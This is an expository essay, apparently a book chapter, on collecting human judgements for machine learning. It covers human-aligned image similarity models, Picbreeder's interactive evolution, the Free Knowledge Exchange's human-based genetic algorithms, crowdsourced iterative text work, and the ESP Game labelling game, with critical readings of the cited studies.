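Muttenthaler and colleagues first took SigLIP-So400m, a network that had learned from images and their captions, and corrected its features without changing the network itself. If x is a picture's list of 1,152 features, the corrected list is x′ = Wx + b, where W is a 1,152-by-1,152 table of numbers and b is a list of 1,152 numbers. They adjusted W and b until the corrected features gave probabilities for the three odd-one-out answers that were close to those for people.

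A single human answer doesn't reveal those probabilities, so the researchers estimated them with *VICE* (2022), which fits an embedding to odd-one-out answers and records how uncertain each coordinate is. They also added a penalty that kept W close to a simple rescaling to preserve what the network had already learned about which pictures are near neighbours. The correction raised agreement on THINGS from 44% to 62%, compared with a ceiling of 67%.

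The researchers then used the corrected network, which they call the teacher, in place of the crowd. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, and sorted the photographs into 500 clusters by their corrected features. They built 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave a probability for each of the three possible answers. At the crowd kernel's $0.15 per object, human comparisons for the same photographs would have cost about $190,000.

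In the last step, the researchers retrained other networks, called students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This changed the students' internal weights, with a penalty for moving them far from their original values. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried training two of the networks directly on the human answers. Both agreed with people less than they did after training on the teacher's labels, and they usually became worse than the original networks at recognising objects from one example. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the networks learned the peculiarities of the 1,854 photographs instead of a general rule.

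### Agreement with people on new pictures

To test the networks beyond THINGS, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out answers about ImageNet pictures from 473 people, with five people per question. The pictures in each question were from three different categories, all from one category, or two from one and one from another. The table shows the share of questions on which each network matched the majority, before and after retraining. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, was not retrained. The last row shows how often one person matched the majority of the other four.

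| Judge | Three categories | One category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, trained to name objects | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43% → 66% | 49% → 60% | 70% → 93% |
| DINOv1, trained on unlabelled images | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2, trained on more unlabelled images | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| SigLIP, trained to match images and captions | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
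| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The retrained networks beat the human figure in two of the three columns, but that figure isn't the highest score a model can achieve. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular of two answers. One person can match the majority of the others at most 70% of the time, while a model that always gives the more popular answer will match the majority of five people 84% of the time. A score of 69% may therefore leave plenty of room for improvement.

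The retrained networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On questions with three different categories, the original networks' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer. After retraining, the correlation was about 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as one person on two kinds of question and somewhat worse on pictures from one category. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched the majority on 55%, 59% and 89% of the questions. These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better. Some studies, such as *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), compare language models with the published THINGS embedding rather than with individual answers. The embedding is an average over people who differ, so a model that agrees closely with it may not give the same answers as any particular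 person.

### How much of the gain came from human judgements

The students learned from a strong network as well as from people. To separate the two influences, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been corrected using human judgements. On questions with three categories, ViT-L still rose from 35% to 58%, about two thirds of its gain with the corrected teacher. DINOv2 fell from 57% to 49%, so all of its improvement depended on the human correction.

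Across the seven students, the corrected teacher did better than the uncorrected one by 8 to 19 percentage points on questions with three categories. On pictures from one category, the advantage was between 0.1 and 7 points. This fits the training data, because three randomly chosen THINGS objects are usually quite different from one another.

The same caution applies to other tasks. After retraining, the students were better at classifying pictures from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons. Students retrained with the uncorrected teacher gained most of that benefit too, though the corrected teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons. Retraining also helped when the test pictures differed from the training pictures, such as when a program learned "dog" from Dalmatians and had to recognise poodles. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose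 by up to 9.5 points.

In another experiment, the researchers picked the 200 pairs of pictures on which the students of the two teachers disagreed most, with both pictures in a pair from the same category. They asked 49 people to rate the similarity of each pair, and all 49 gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that were closer together under the corrected teacher. But the instructions told people to ignore superficial visual features, and the uncorrected teacher's student seemed to rely on such features, including whether a photograph was in colour. The result therefore supports the correction for similarity of content, but doesn't show whether it helps with tasks such as matching tiles by colour.

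### Where alignment did not help

Retraining improved agreement with people's similarity ratings within the categories of animals and cars, but made no apparent difference within fruits, vegetables or furniture. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few objects in the last three categories.

DINOv1 did not improve on pictures from one category, where it was already the best of the original networks. It also became worse at matching people's judgements of distorted image patches, although it improved on patches produced by image-processing software. The SigLIP networks lost some accuracy on corrupted photographs and on drawings and sculptures of objects. A newer version, SigLIP2, gained little or lost accuracy across the tests with unusual pictures.

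### Pictures unlike the ones people judged

A learned judge removes the need to ask people about every picture, because it applies their answers about some pictures to the rest. If ten people answer the same question, their careless mistakes tend to cancel out, but a learned judge asked ten times makes the same mistake ten times. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that using more than 10 million labels brought no further benefit on other tasks, as one would expect when every label comes from the same source. Reward models, which replace human judges of behaviour, also risk repeating the same mistakes.

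The correction also can't separate two pictures that have the same original features x, because their corrected features Wx + b will be the same whatever W and b are. Human judgements can change how much weight each feature gets, but they can't restore a distinction that is missing from the original features. The crowd kernel didn't have this limit, since it recovered the difference between vowels and consonants from people's answers alone.

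Agreement also improved on other collections of photographs, but these too showed mostly ordinary objects. Floor tiles are a harder case because they all belong to one category, where the human correction added least. The people who made the THINGS judgements never compared one tile with another, yet the teacher would still produce confident-looking probabilities for tile 434.

The shop could find out how far to trust them by collecting some human answers about tiles. With 400 answers, it could estimate the judge's agreement with people to within about 5 percentage points. At the crowd kernel's prices, those answers would cost less than $2.

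## Picbreeder, where people breed pictures by eye

A similarity map can help a shop find a tile among those it has, but it cannot design a new one. When nobody can define the target, a program can make variations on a design and let a person choose which to keep. This method is called interactive evolutionary computation, or interactive evolution, and it is a genetic algorithm in which a person does the selecting. The computer generates all the candidates, unlike in systems where people also make them.

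The first well-known example is the biomorph program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* in 1986. It drew branching stick figures from a short list of numbers. Dawkins picked a figure he liked, the program drew slightly altered copies of it, and he picked again. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed later uses, from music and industrial design to fitting hearing aids, where only the wearer can judge the result.

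Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by eye and could continue from each other's results. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site worked and how people used it in its first three years.

### From coordinates to a picture

Each Picbreeder picture comes from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network. The program gives the network a pixel's x and y coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and the pixel's distance from the centre. The network returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Repeating this for every pixel produces the picture.

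Each node in the network multiplies each number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A sine produces repeating patterns, and a bell curve produces symmetrical ones. Suppose the brightness is the absolute value of 2·exp(−(wx)²) − 1, where w is the weight on x. With w at 1, the brightness is 1 in the middle, falls to 0 at x = ±0.83 and rises to 0.26 at the edges, which makes a bright vertical band with a dark line on each side. If a mutation changes w to 2, both dark lines move in to ±0.42 and the edges turn almost white. One weight moves both lines because the formula gives x and −x the same value.

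Picbreeder mutates its networks with NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), an algorithm that changes weights and occasionally adds a connection or a node. The networks start very small and grow over the generations. If the user picks several parents, NEAT also combines their networks.

Secretan and colleagues evolved some networks using random choices instead of a person's, to see what the encoding produces without human taste. The pictures had structure, unlike random pixels, but didn't look like anything familiar. The recognisable faces and animals on the site therefore depended on people's choices.

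### Fifteen pictures at a time

A user sees 15 pictures, clicks on one or more, and presses a button to get 15 new ones bred from them. They can ask for another set if none appeals, go back to an earlier generation, or make the mutations larger or smaller. They can publish a picture they like, and anyone can then "branch" it by starting a new series from a copy of its network. The original stays on the site, so two people can take the same picture in different directions.

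Branching avoids having to combine people's tastes. On an earlier website, the Living Image Project, visitors voted on a single shared population of pictures, and each new generation required 300 votes. Secretan and colleagues report that the project took 14 months and 8,346 votes to produce 25 generations, and that people who wanted different things could cancel out each other's votes.

Picbreeder opened on 1 August 2007. Three years later it had over 500 registered users and had received over 85,000 visits. Registered users and anonymous visitors had together made more than 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 pictures. The researchers had made 827 of the pictures, and one user had published over 2,500. *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley's slides about the site's first seven years, lists totals of almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users. A new team revived the site in 2020.

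The average published picture took 20 generations in its final session and 151 in total, counting the sessions of its ancestors. Each generation of a user's choices therefore contributed to about seven published pictures on average.

Pictures with more generations behind them were hardly more popular, however. Secretan and colleagues found that 98% of the 763 top-rated pictures had more than 20 generations behind them, which is more than one person usually manages without branching from someone else's picture. But the top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 for all pictures, and the correlation between a picture's generations and its rating was only 0.09.

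### What the choices leave behind

Picbreeder uses each click once, to decide which networks reproduce. This produces a family tree of pictures, but Picbreeder never fits a utility function that could score a picture nobody has seen. Users' ratings of published pictures also apply only to the pictures they rated. The crowd kernel, by contrast, turns people's answers into a map that can predict new answers.

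Utilities fitted to Picbreeder's records afterwards would be hard to interpret. The site keeps every picture in each published series, so there is plenty of data. If each selection means the user preferred one picture to the 14 others, the records contain about two million comparisons. But a user may pick a dull picture because it could lead to a better one, or pick a fish because they have been trying to breed one for ten generations. The Bradley–Terry model gives each picture one utility, so it would treat these choices as evidence about a single shared taste.

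### Breeding the same pictures by formula

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a program could breed pictures that people had bred by eye, such as a skull, when given the finished picture as its goal. They used six grey pictures from Picbreeder as targets and kept the same kind of network and the same mutation software, but replaced the person with a formula for how closely a picture matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations. A full run therefore examined 4.5 million pictures, whereas the people who bred the original skull needed 74 generations of 15, or about 1,100 pictures.

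The formula compares the grey values of the two pictures at each of 128 by 128 pixels, and the changes in grey between neighbouring pixels. A difference of δ is penalised by 1 − exp(−5δ). If E is the average penalty, the picture's score is 1 − E², and a run succeeded if it reached a score above 0.75.

| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations, by formula | Generations, originally | Connections, by formula | Connections, originally |
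|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The figures for the formula are averages over successful runs. Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded, and even those produced networks with more connections than the originals.

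The pass mark was probably not too strict. Under the published formula, a picture could differ from the target by about 14% everywhere and still pass. Woolley and Stanley describe the pass mark as an average error of 5.75%, which is correct only if E is not squared. The formula could also guide an easy search. When the researchers supplied the correct wiring for the Simple picture and left only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

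### The argument from stepping stones

Woolley and Stanley blame the failures on having a fixed goal. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The people who picked those pictures liked them for their own sake and didn't know they would lead to a skull. The Eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations. A search that rewards resemblance to the finished picture would discard such ancestors, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would discard them more reliably.

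*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a search benefits from rewarding closeness to it. Novelty search instead rewards a program for doing something new. Woolley and Stanley describe earlier experiments in which it solved mazes with misleading dead ends more often than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit.

Picbreeder's records give some support to keeping unpromising pictures. Most of its top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, so a site that allowed breeding only from top-rated pictures would not have produced most of them.

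But the comparison in the table is unfair to the formula, because finding a particular picture again is much harder than finding some interesting picture, whether a person or a formula does the choosing. The Simple picture was generated at random rather than bred, and it took one generation only because nobody was looking for it. The skull is likewise one of thousands of pictures that people happened to reach. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person.

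They reply that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of interesting pictures, of which the skull is just one. That is reasonable, but their experiment didn't measure that supply. A better test would give people and an automated search the same number of pictures to look through, then ask other people how many of the results were interesting.

Another possible explanation for the failures is that the settings of the automated search kept its networks near one size, too large for easy targets and too small for hard ones. The paper shows the final networks from half of the runs, and all 60 have between 15 and 34 connections, whatever the target. That is more than the Simple picture needed, but far fewer than the 57 connections of the original skull or the 75 of the butterfly. If the settings did limit the networks this way, the goal itself may not have caused either problem.

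The result also depends on how the program measures distance and how it encodes a picture. Pixel distance gives a poor score to a perfect skull shifted slightly to one side. The penalty also levels off as the difference grows. Reducing a pixel's difference from 1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty by only 0.08, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.63, so a search still far from the target gets little guidance. A measure closer to human judgement might help with both problems, but it still wouldn't reward a doughnut for being a step towards a skull.

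Picbreeder encodes each picture as a network, and one mutation can change the whole picture, so an improvement in one place often causes damage in another. If a picture were encoded as a list of grey values, one for each pixel, a search could correct one pixel at a time, and each correction would make the picture look a little more like a skull.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) gave direct evidence that the failure is not inevitable. They trained networks to copy the skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder by reducing pixel error with gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affects the error and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. This reproduced all three pictures almost exactly when every node was connected to all the nodes in the next layer, but it got stuck in all three attempts with the sparse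 wiring of the original skull network. Whether a written goal leads to the skull therefore depends on the network and the search method.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the copies worked inside. They first rewrote each Picbreeder network in regular layers, without changing what it computed. They then trained a copy, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same picture. Because every node has a value at every pixel, they could display each node's output as a picture.

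In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The researchers call this a unified factored representation, because it stores each feature once and keeps different features apart. In the trained copy, the layers show irregular patches, and the two halves become symmetrical only at the final output. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation.

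The difference matters when someone changes a weight. Changing some single weights in the Picbreeder skull opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, while changing a weight in the trained copy smears or breaks up the picture. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder apple swings the stem without disturbing the rest. The researchers chose which examples to show, but they also published the results for every weight. They found the same contrast when they changed many weights at once in random directions. Trained copies that used a more conventional type of node were also disorganised.

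Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains the difference. People chose a symmetrical pattern long before the skull appeared, and later pictures inherited it. Users also tend to abandon a picture whose offspring are all ugly, so the pictures that last are those whose offspring look good. If this is right, people's choices shape the networks so that mutations are more likely to produce something people like, even though the networks have no way to evaluate the result.

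However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human choice. The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, had far fewer connections, and changed by mutation instead of gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much NEAT contributed. They cite Woolley and Stanley's oversized networks as a sign that the lack of a fixed goal matters more, but the search settings may explain the size of those networks. The comparison also covers only three pictures and relies on people to judge which changes are meaningful. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same internal disorder, but they support this hypothesis mainly with examples of inconsistent answers.

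A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), extends the comparison to networks that lose old abilities as they learn new ones. It again uses Picbreeder networks as its examples of good organisation, so it does not independently test what makes them well organised.

### When the person gets tired

The main limit of interactive evolution is user fatigue. Secretan and colleagues cite Takagi for the estimate that one person normally lasts 10 to 20 generations. A person who sees 15 pictures per generation has seen 300 after 20 generations. An automated run in the Woolley and Stanley experiment could examine 4.5 million pictures. At one picture per second, a person would need 52 days without sleep to look at that many.

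Branching spreads the work over many people. In one example, a user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from scratch, and a later user turned it into a different landscape in 14 because the shoreline and skyline were already there. But this works only if enough people want to take part. Most of Picbreeder's visitors just looked around, and ten users published over half of its top-rated pictures.

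Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007) tried to make each judgement easier by combining interactive evolution with an eye-tracker. They applied it to a version of One-Max, a standard exercise in which the best answer is known to be a string of ones. Success on this stand-in target doesn't show that eye movements reveal which picture someone would want to breed from.

A program can also start with better candidates. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) uses networks already trained to generate art, and evolves the lists of numbers that those networks turn into images. Users then don't have to start from blobs, but they can reach only images the networks can make.

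Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, had a program estimate the user's scores for designs of tiny mechanical resonators, so that the user had less to evaluate. Unlike Picbreeder, such a system contains a function that can score new candidates. The search may then favour designs that the function overrates, and the user may not see enough of them to notice.

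## The Free Knowledge Exchange, where people both invent and judge

A Picbreeder user can only choose among the pictures the program offers. Someone who thinks a skull needs wider eyes has to keep breeding until a mutation widens them. In the summer of 1998, Alexander Kosorukoff launched a website in Russia, the Free Knowledge Exchange, where people both made and judged the candidates, which were answers to questions in ordinary language. Users could write a new answer, alter one, combine two or say which they preferred, and they decided which of these to do next. The program stored the answers and picked which ones to show.

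Kosorukoff later analysed the site as a genetic algorithm in which people carry out the genetic operations, and called the method a human-based genetic algorithm. Unlike in an interactive genetic algorithm, people create the candidates as well as judge them.

| Type of genetic algorithm | Who makes new candidates | Who selects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Program | Program | Woolley and Stanley's search for the skull |
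| Interactive | Program | People | Picbreeder |
| Human-based | People | People | Free Knowledge Exchange |

People can also create candidates for a program to select from, as in a programming contest where automatic tests pick the winner. Kruse and Connor (2016), in *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds*, find the name "human-based" slightly misleading because the method doesn't have to use people for everything. For them, its defining feature is that each operator can be assigned to any agent, human or computational. A program might recombine the candidates while a person and a second program both select.

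### One question through two rounds

Suppose someone asks how to keep a cat off a couch. The population of answers starts out empty, and one of the operations is writing a first answer. One user writes "Cover the couch with foil so that it feels unpleasant." Another writes "Put a warm cushion on the windowsill." A third suggests shouting at the cat. The program shows the answers to other users, who mostly prefer the foil and the cushion, so shouting drops out of the population.

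In the second round, the program shows the two surviving answers to a new user, who combines them into a suggestion to cover the couch with foil for two weeks and put a warm cushion on the windowsill so that the cat has somewhere better to sleep. Another user replaces the foil in the first answer with double-sided tape. Users then compare the new answers with the old ones, and the best go on to a third round.

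The program treats each answer as a string of characters with a record of people's preferences, much as the crowd kernel identified each tile only by its number. It therefore needs no information about cats or grammar, but, like Picbreeder, it also ends up with no way to score an answer nobody has judged.

A plain genetic algorithm would recombine the two answers by cutting each in one place and joining the first part of one to the second part of the other. Cutting after "foil" and after "cushion" produces "Cover the couch with foil on the windowsill" and "Put a warm cushion so that it feels unpleasant." In 1998 nobody knew how to program a much better method. In *Interactive One-Max Problem*, Cheng and Kosorukoff (2004) give this as the reason interactive genetic algorithms could not search for answers in natural language. The Free Knowledge Exchange gave people cut-and-paste controls to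 recombine answers themselves.

Kosorukoff also had a motive unrelated to the limits of software. In *Human Based Genetic Algorithm*, he wrote that people naturally prefer creating to criticising, but interactive genetic algorithms only let them criticise.

Selection by users is less reliable if they can see how others have voted, because a few early votes can sway the later ones. The final total may then reflect the opinions of the first few voters. Sites that hide the totals from users until they have voted avoid most of this problem.

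### Steering sixteen colours towards white

The Free Knowledge Exchange provides little evidence that human invention improves the search. Cheng and Kosorukoff report that its users had evaluated it favourably and that small groups had used the method to develop stories and marketing slogans, but that nobody had measured how much the human operators contributed. To measure this, they needed a task that a program could also handle, so they replaced sentences with colours.

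A computer commonly stores a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Each number takes 8 bits, so a colour is a string of 24 ones and zeros, and pure white is 24 ones. The task was therefore a version of One-Max in which people saw colours instead of bits.

Ten people with no background in evolutionary computation used a program to try to breed the colour white. It showed 16 colours at a time, and the user clicked on the ones they liked. The program picked each parent for the next generation from the chosen colours 90% of the time and from the rest 10% of the time. Users of the selection-only version could only click, while the human-based version also gave each colour a slider that altered how the program had made it.

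If the colour came from recombination, the slider moved the point where the program had cut the parents. Suppose the parents are red (255, 0, 0) and cyan (0, 255, 255). Taking the first 12 bits from red and the last 12 from cyan gives (255, 15, 255), a magenta. Moving the cut to the 8th bit gives (255, 255, 255), which is white. If the colour came from mutation, the slider changed which bits the program had flipped. Flipping the last bit of a component changes it by 1, while flipping the first changes it by 128, so moving the slider could turn an invisible mutation into an obvious one.

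People cannot reliably tell pure white from colours very close to it, so Cheng and Kosorukoff counted a colour as white if it was at least as close to pure white as (245, 245, 245). They measured closeness by total brightness, by straight-line distance from pure white, and by the lowest of the three colour components, which is the strictest measure. A pale yellow of (255, 255, 225) passes by total brightness but fails by the other two.

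Each person also did the task with two ways of updating the population. The generational version replaces all the colours at once, and the steady-state version replaces only some at a time.

| Measure | Generational, selection only | Generational, with sliders | Steady-state, selection only | Steady-state, with sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generations to white, by total brightness | 13 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
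| Generations to white, by distance | 14 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Generations to white, by lowest component | 27 | 11 | 19 | 6 |
| Seconds per generation | 5.5 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Seconds to white, by lowest component | 147.6 | 103.8 | 125.7 | 92.3 |

The sliders cut the number of generations by more than half on every measure. They cut the time by less, about 30% in the generational version and 27% in the steady-state version, because people spent longer on each generation.

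Cheng and Kosorukoff say the results strongly support using human innovation even where a program could do all of it. That claim is too confident for a study of ten people that reports averages without showing how much those people differed. Everyone also did the four runs in the same order, that of the table's columns, so they had always practised without sliders before using them.

Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because people slowed down when the sliders were taken away for the third run. Generations rose from 11 in the second run to 19 in the third, and time rose from 104 to 126 seconds. This comparison is also imperfect, because the third run updated the population differently and people may have been getting tired.

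A bigger problem is that the sliders allowed little invention. A user could not ask for a lighter colour or mix two colours as a painter would. Cheng and Kosorukoff left out such controls because people would have reached white in one or two steps, making the comparison useless. With at least 23 positions on each of 16 sliders, users could reach about 370 colours in each generation instead of 16. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from selecting among more candidates rather than from invention.

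White is also a stand-in target that anyone could write as a one-line program. Everybody knew what they were looking for and could tell when a slider was moving the right way, but someone looking for a wall colour that feels restful might not know which way to move it.

### Paid workers who improve one another's text

Little, Chilton and colleagues provided better-measured evidence about language, the Free Knowledge Exchange's domain, in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010). They paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe images, invent company names and decipher blurred text. Workers in the iterative version saw what earlier workers had produced, while the same number in the parallel version each started from scratch. The researchers coordinated the work with the toolkit they had introduced in *TurKit*, which lets a program call on workers as it would call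 a subroutine.

For each of 30 images, six workers were each paid 2 cents to write a factual description of at most 500 characters. In the iterative version, five votes at 1 cent each decided whether a new description beat the best one so far, and the next worker started from the winner. In the parallel version, similar votes picked the best of six independent descriptions. In both versions, a finished description cost 37 cents, with 12 cents for writing and 25 cents for voting.

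Other workers then rated the winners from 1 to 10. The iterative descriptions averaged 7.9 and the parallel ones 7.4, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The iterative descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters compared with 241, and longer descriptions generally got higher ratings. Each extra character was associated with a rating about 0.005 points higher, so the 95 extra characters account for 0.48 of the 0.5-point gap. After the researchers adjusted for length, no significant difference remained.

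The gain may still be real, since the workers were asked for facts and a longer description can include more of them. Workers spent an average of about 211 seconds in both versions, but those in the iterative version could build on earlier work, and 83% of their edits kept some of the existing text. In 31% of cases they mainly added to the end, and in 13% they mainly trimmed. The ratings don't separate credit for useful detail from credit for length itself.

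The researchers made up six companies to name, and six workers in each version suggested five names apiece. Workers in the iterative version saw all the names suggested so far. Their names averaged 6.4 out of 10, and the average reached 6.7 by the sixth worker. Names in the parallel version, where people worked alone, averaged 6.2 but included the top-rated name for four of the six companies. For a headphone shop, the best parallel name was "music brain", at 8.3, while the best iterative name was "Easy on the Ears", at 7.3.

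Little and colleagues suggest that seeing other people's names raises the average rating but makes it harder to think of something very different. For an online chat company, the first worker used "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two workers. In the parallel tasks, only three of the fifteen names contained the word. The ratings of the iterative names also had a lower variance, 0.68 compared with 0.9 for the parallel names.

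The evidence that people working alone produce the best names is weaker. If both versions were equally good, there would still be a 69% chance that one or the other would win at least four times out of six. The researchers also fitted bell curves to the ratings, and the parallel curve is higher above 8.04. But under these curves, only 2.6% of parallel names and 2.3% of iterative names score above that point, which is less than one name per company in either version.

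Reading the blurred text was the only one of the three tasks with correct answers. Sixteen workers in each version tried to read each of 12 passages, for 5 cents each, and the program took the most common guess for each word. The iterative version got 65% of the words right and the parallel version 62%, not a significant difference. If the program had picked the correct guess whenever somebody had made one, the parallel version would have led 76% to 71%, but that difference isn't significant either.

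On one passage, the iterative version got only 30% right. The passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but by the eighth worker, the guessed text invited the reader to ask about anything. The wrong version made some sense, so later workers left most of it unchanged and filled in words around it. Several people who saw the same passage without anyone's guesses read it almost perfectly. A worker on a different passage complained that the words already filled in made it hard to see any others.

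Only the image description task had workers vote between writing steps, as a human-based genetic algorithm does. Workers naming companies saw every earlier suggestion, and workers reading blurred text saw the latest guess. Voting might not have corrected the misread passage, because the voters would have seen the same blurred text. Little and colleagues suggest running several chains separately and continuing the best one, so that one bad guess cannot ruin the final result. The Free Knowledge Exchange had some of this protection because it kept many answers to a question.

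In the company-name task, the average improved but the variety shrank. These results are a reason for caution about the claim in *Human-Based Evolutionary Computing* (Nickerson, 2013) that when a crowd creates, ranks, alters and combines ideas, the final ideas will be better than the first on every dimension measured.

### When a program can rewrite a sentence

*Evolutionary Computation-Assisted Brainwriting for Large-Scale Online Ideation* (2021) describes a system that still leaves recombination to people, who read others' ideas and write new ones based on them. It notes that a program could generate ideas by combining words, but that these might be worse than human ones, and that participants would have the heavy, unenjoyable job of evaluating a great many of them.

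Language models have since removed the original obstacle. A model told to combine the foil answer and the cushion answer can easily produce a sensible third. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) uses this ability in a genetic algorithm called Mind Evolution. Its candidates are plain-text solutions to planning problems, and a language model recombines and mutates them when prompted. The algorithm divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good solutions, which resembles the separate chains that Little and colleagues suggested for people.

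Mind Evolution selects by a fitness score, however, so it suits problems where a program can calculate how good a plan is. The same is true of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Its language models propose changes to programs, and a human-written evaluator runs and scores each result. People can write an evaluator that measures how fast a program runs, but not one that measures whether a couch looks comfortable.

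For goals like that, people can select while a model invents. Lanzi and Loiacono (2023) describe such a process in *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models as Evolutionary Engines for Online Interactive Collaborative Game Design*. It starts with a design brief and a set of game ideas, which can come from a language model or from the users. The users give feedback, and the algorithm selects, recombines and mutates the most promising designs, using the language model to write the new text. They tried it on three game design tasks with designers who worked together remotely.

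In the earlier table's terms, this is mostly an interactive genetic algorithm again, with people as critics and a program as creator. Kosorukoff's other motive still applies, since people may enjoy inventing more than judging, however capable the model is. People can also contribute information that a model has no access to, such as what happened when they put foil on their own couch. If one model writes every candidate, the answers may be even more alike than those of workers who read each other's suggestions.

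A language model could also do the selecting if someone can describe in words what to look for. But then its judgement replaces people's, so someone has to check whether the two agree.

If people do select, a fast writer gives them more to read. At 240 words a minute, reading 15 answers of 60 words takes almost four minutes, while a Picbreeder user can look over 15 pictures in seconds. In the image-description experiment, where people did both the writing and the judging, judging cost twice as much as writing. When a model writes for almost nothing, nearly all of the cost is in getting people to judge.

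## The ESP Game and Matchin, which collect judgements through play

One way to avoid paying people to judge is to make judging enjoyable. In the ESP Game, two strangers look at the same image online and score points when they type the same word, which becomes a label that search engines can use. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) introduced the game when no program could reliably name the contents of ordinary photographs.

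The ESP Game is an example of human computation. Law and von Ahn (2011), in *Human Computation*, ask how such systems can get people to answer truthfully and how to combine unreliable answers when nobody has the correct ones. These questions are hard because the program usually can't check the answers. If it could recognise a good label for a photograph, it could try every word in the dictionary and wouldn't need people. The ESP Game accepts an answer when a second person gives it independently.

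### A round of the game

The ESP Game pairs players at random and gives them no way to communicate. Both see the same image and type guesses, but neither sees the other's. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the second types "handbag" and then "purse". They have now both typed "purse", so they score and move on to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to match on up to 15 images, and can skip one only if both ask to.

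The instructions are to think like each other, not to describe the image. Since the image is the only thing the two players have in common, describing it is the easiest way to match.

The next time the game shows that image, it displays "purse" beside it as a taboo word. Players cannot guess the word, its plural or any phrase that contains it. Each later match adds another taboo word, and the game displays up to six. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected the first matches to be general words such as "man" and wanted to push later players towards more specific ones. When pairs keep skipping an image, the game stops showing it for several months.

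Players could defeat the game by agreeing in advance to type "a" for every image. To make this harder, the server starts games only every 30 seconds, so friends who log in together are unlikely to be paired. It also does not pair players with the same internet address. If pairs suddenly start matching much faster, the server can give players recordings of earlier games as partners. The recordings also let someone play when nobody else is online.

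Another common safeguard is to mix in test images with known labels and distrust players who mislabel them. The crowd kernel experiment similarly included triplets on which almost everyone agreed. Von Ahn and Dabbish relied on the other measures. They also described a stricter rule that would accept a label only after several pairs had matched on it, but the version they ran needed only one pair.

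### How good the labels were

In the four months to 10 December 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each. A pair of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could in 31 days have given one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index. Science News Explores' *Games with a Purpose* gives a later total of more than 20 million descriptions.

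Von Ahn and Dabbish tested the labels in three ways. They searched for ten randomly chosen labels, including "dog", "smiling" and "green", and every image returned fitted its label. They then asked 15 people who had not played during the trial to describe 20 images in six words each. For every image, these people together gave at least five of the game's six labels, and their three most common words were all among the labels. Finally, 15 other people looked at 20 images with six labels each. They said they would use an average of 5.1 of the six labels to describe an image to someone who couldn't see it, and that an average of 0.1 had nothing to do with the image.

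The last two tests drew their images from the first 1,023 to receive more than five labels, so they left out images on which players had trouble agreeing. The tests also show mainly that the labels were correct, and a correct label can still be of little use if it gives only information a searcher could have guessed.

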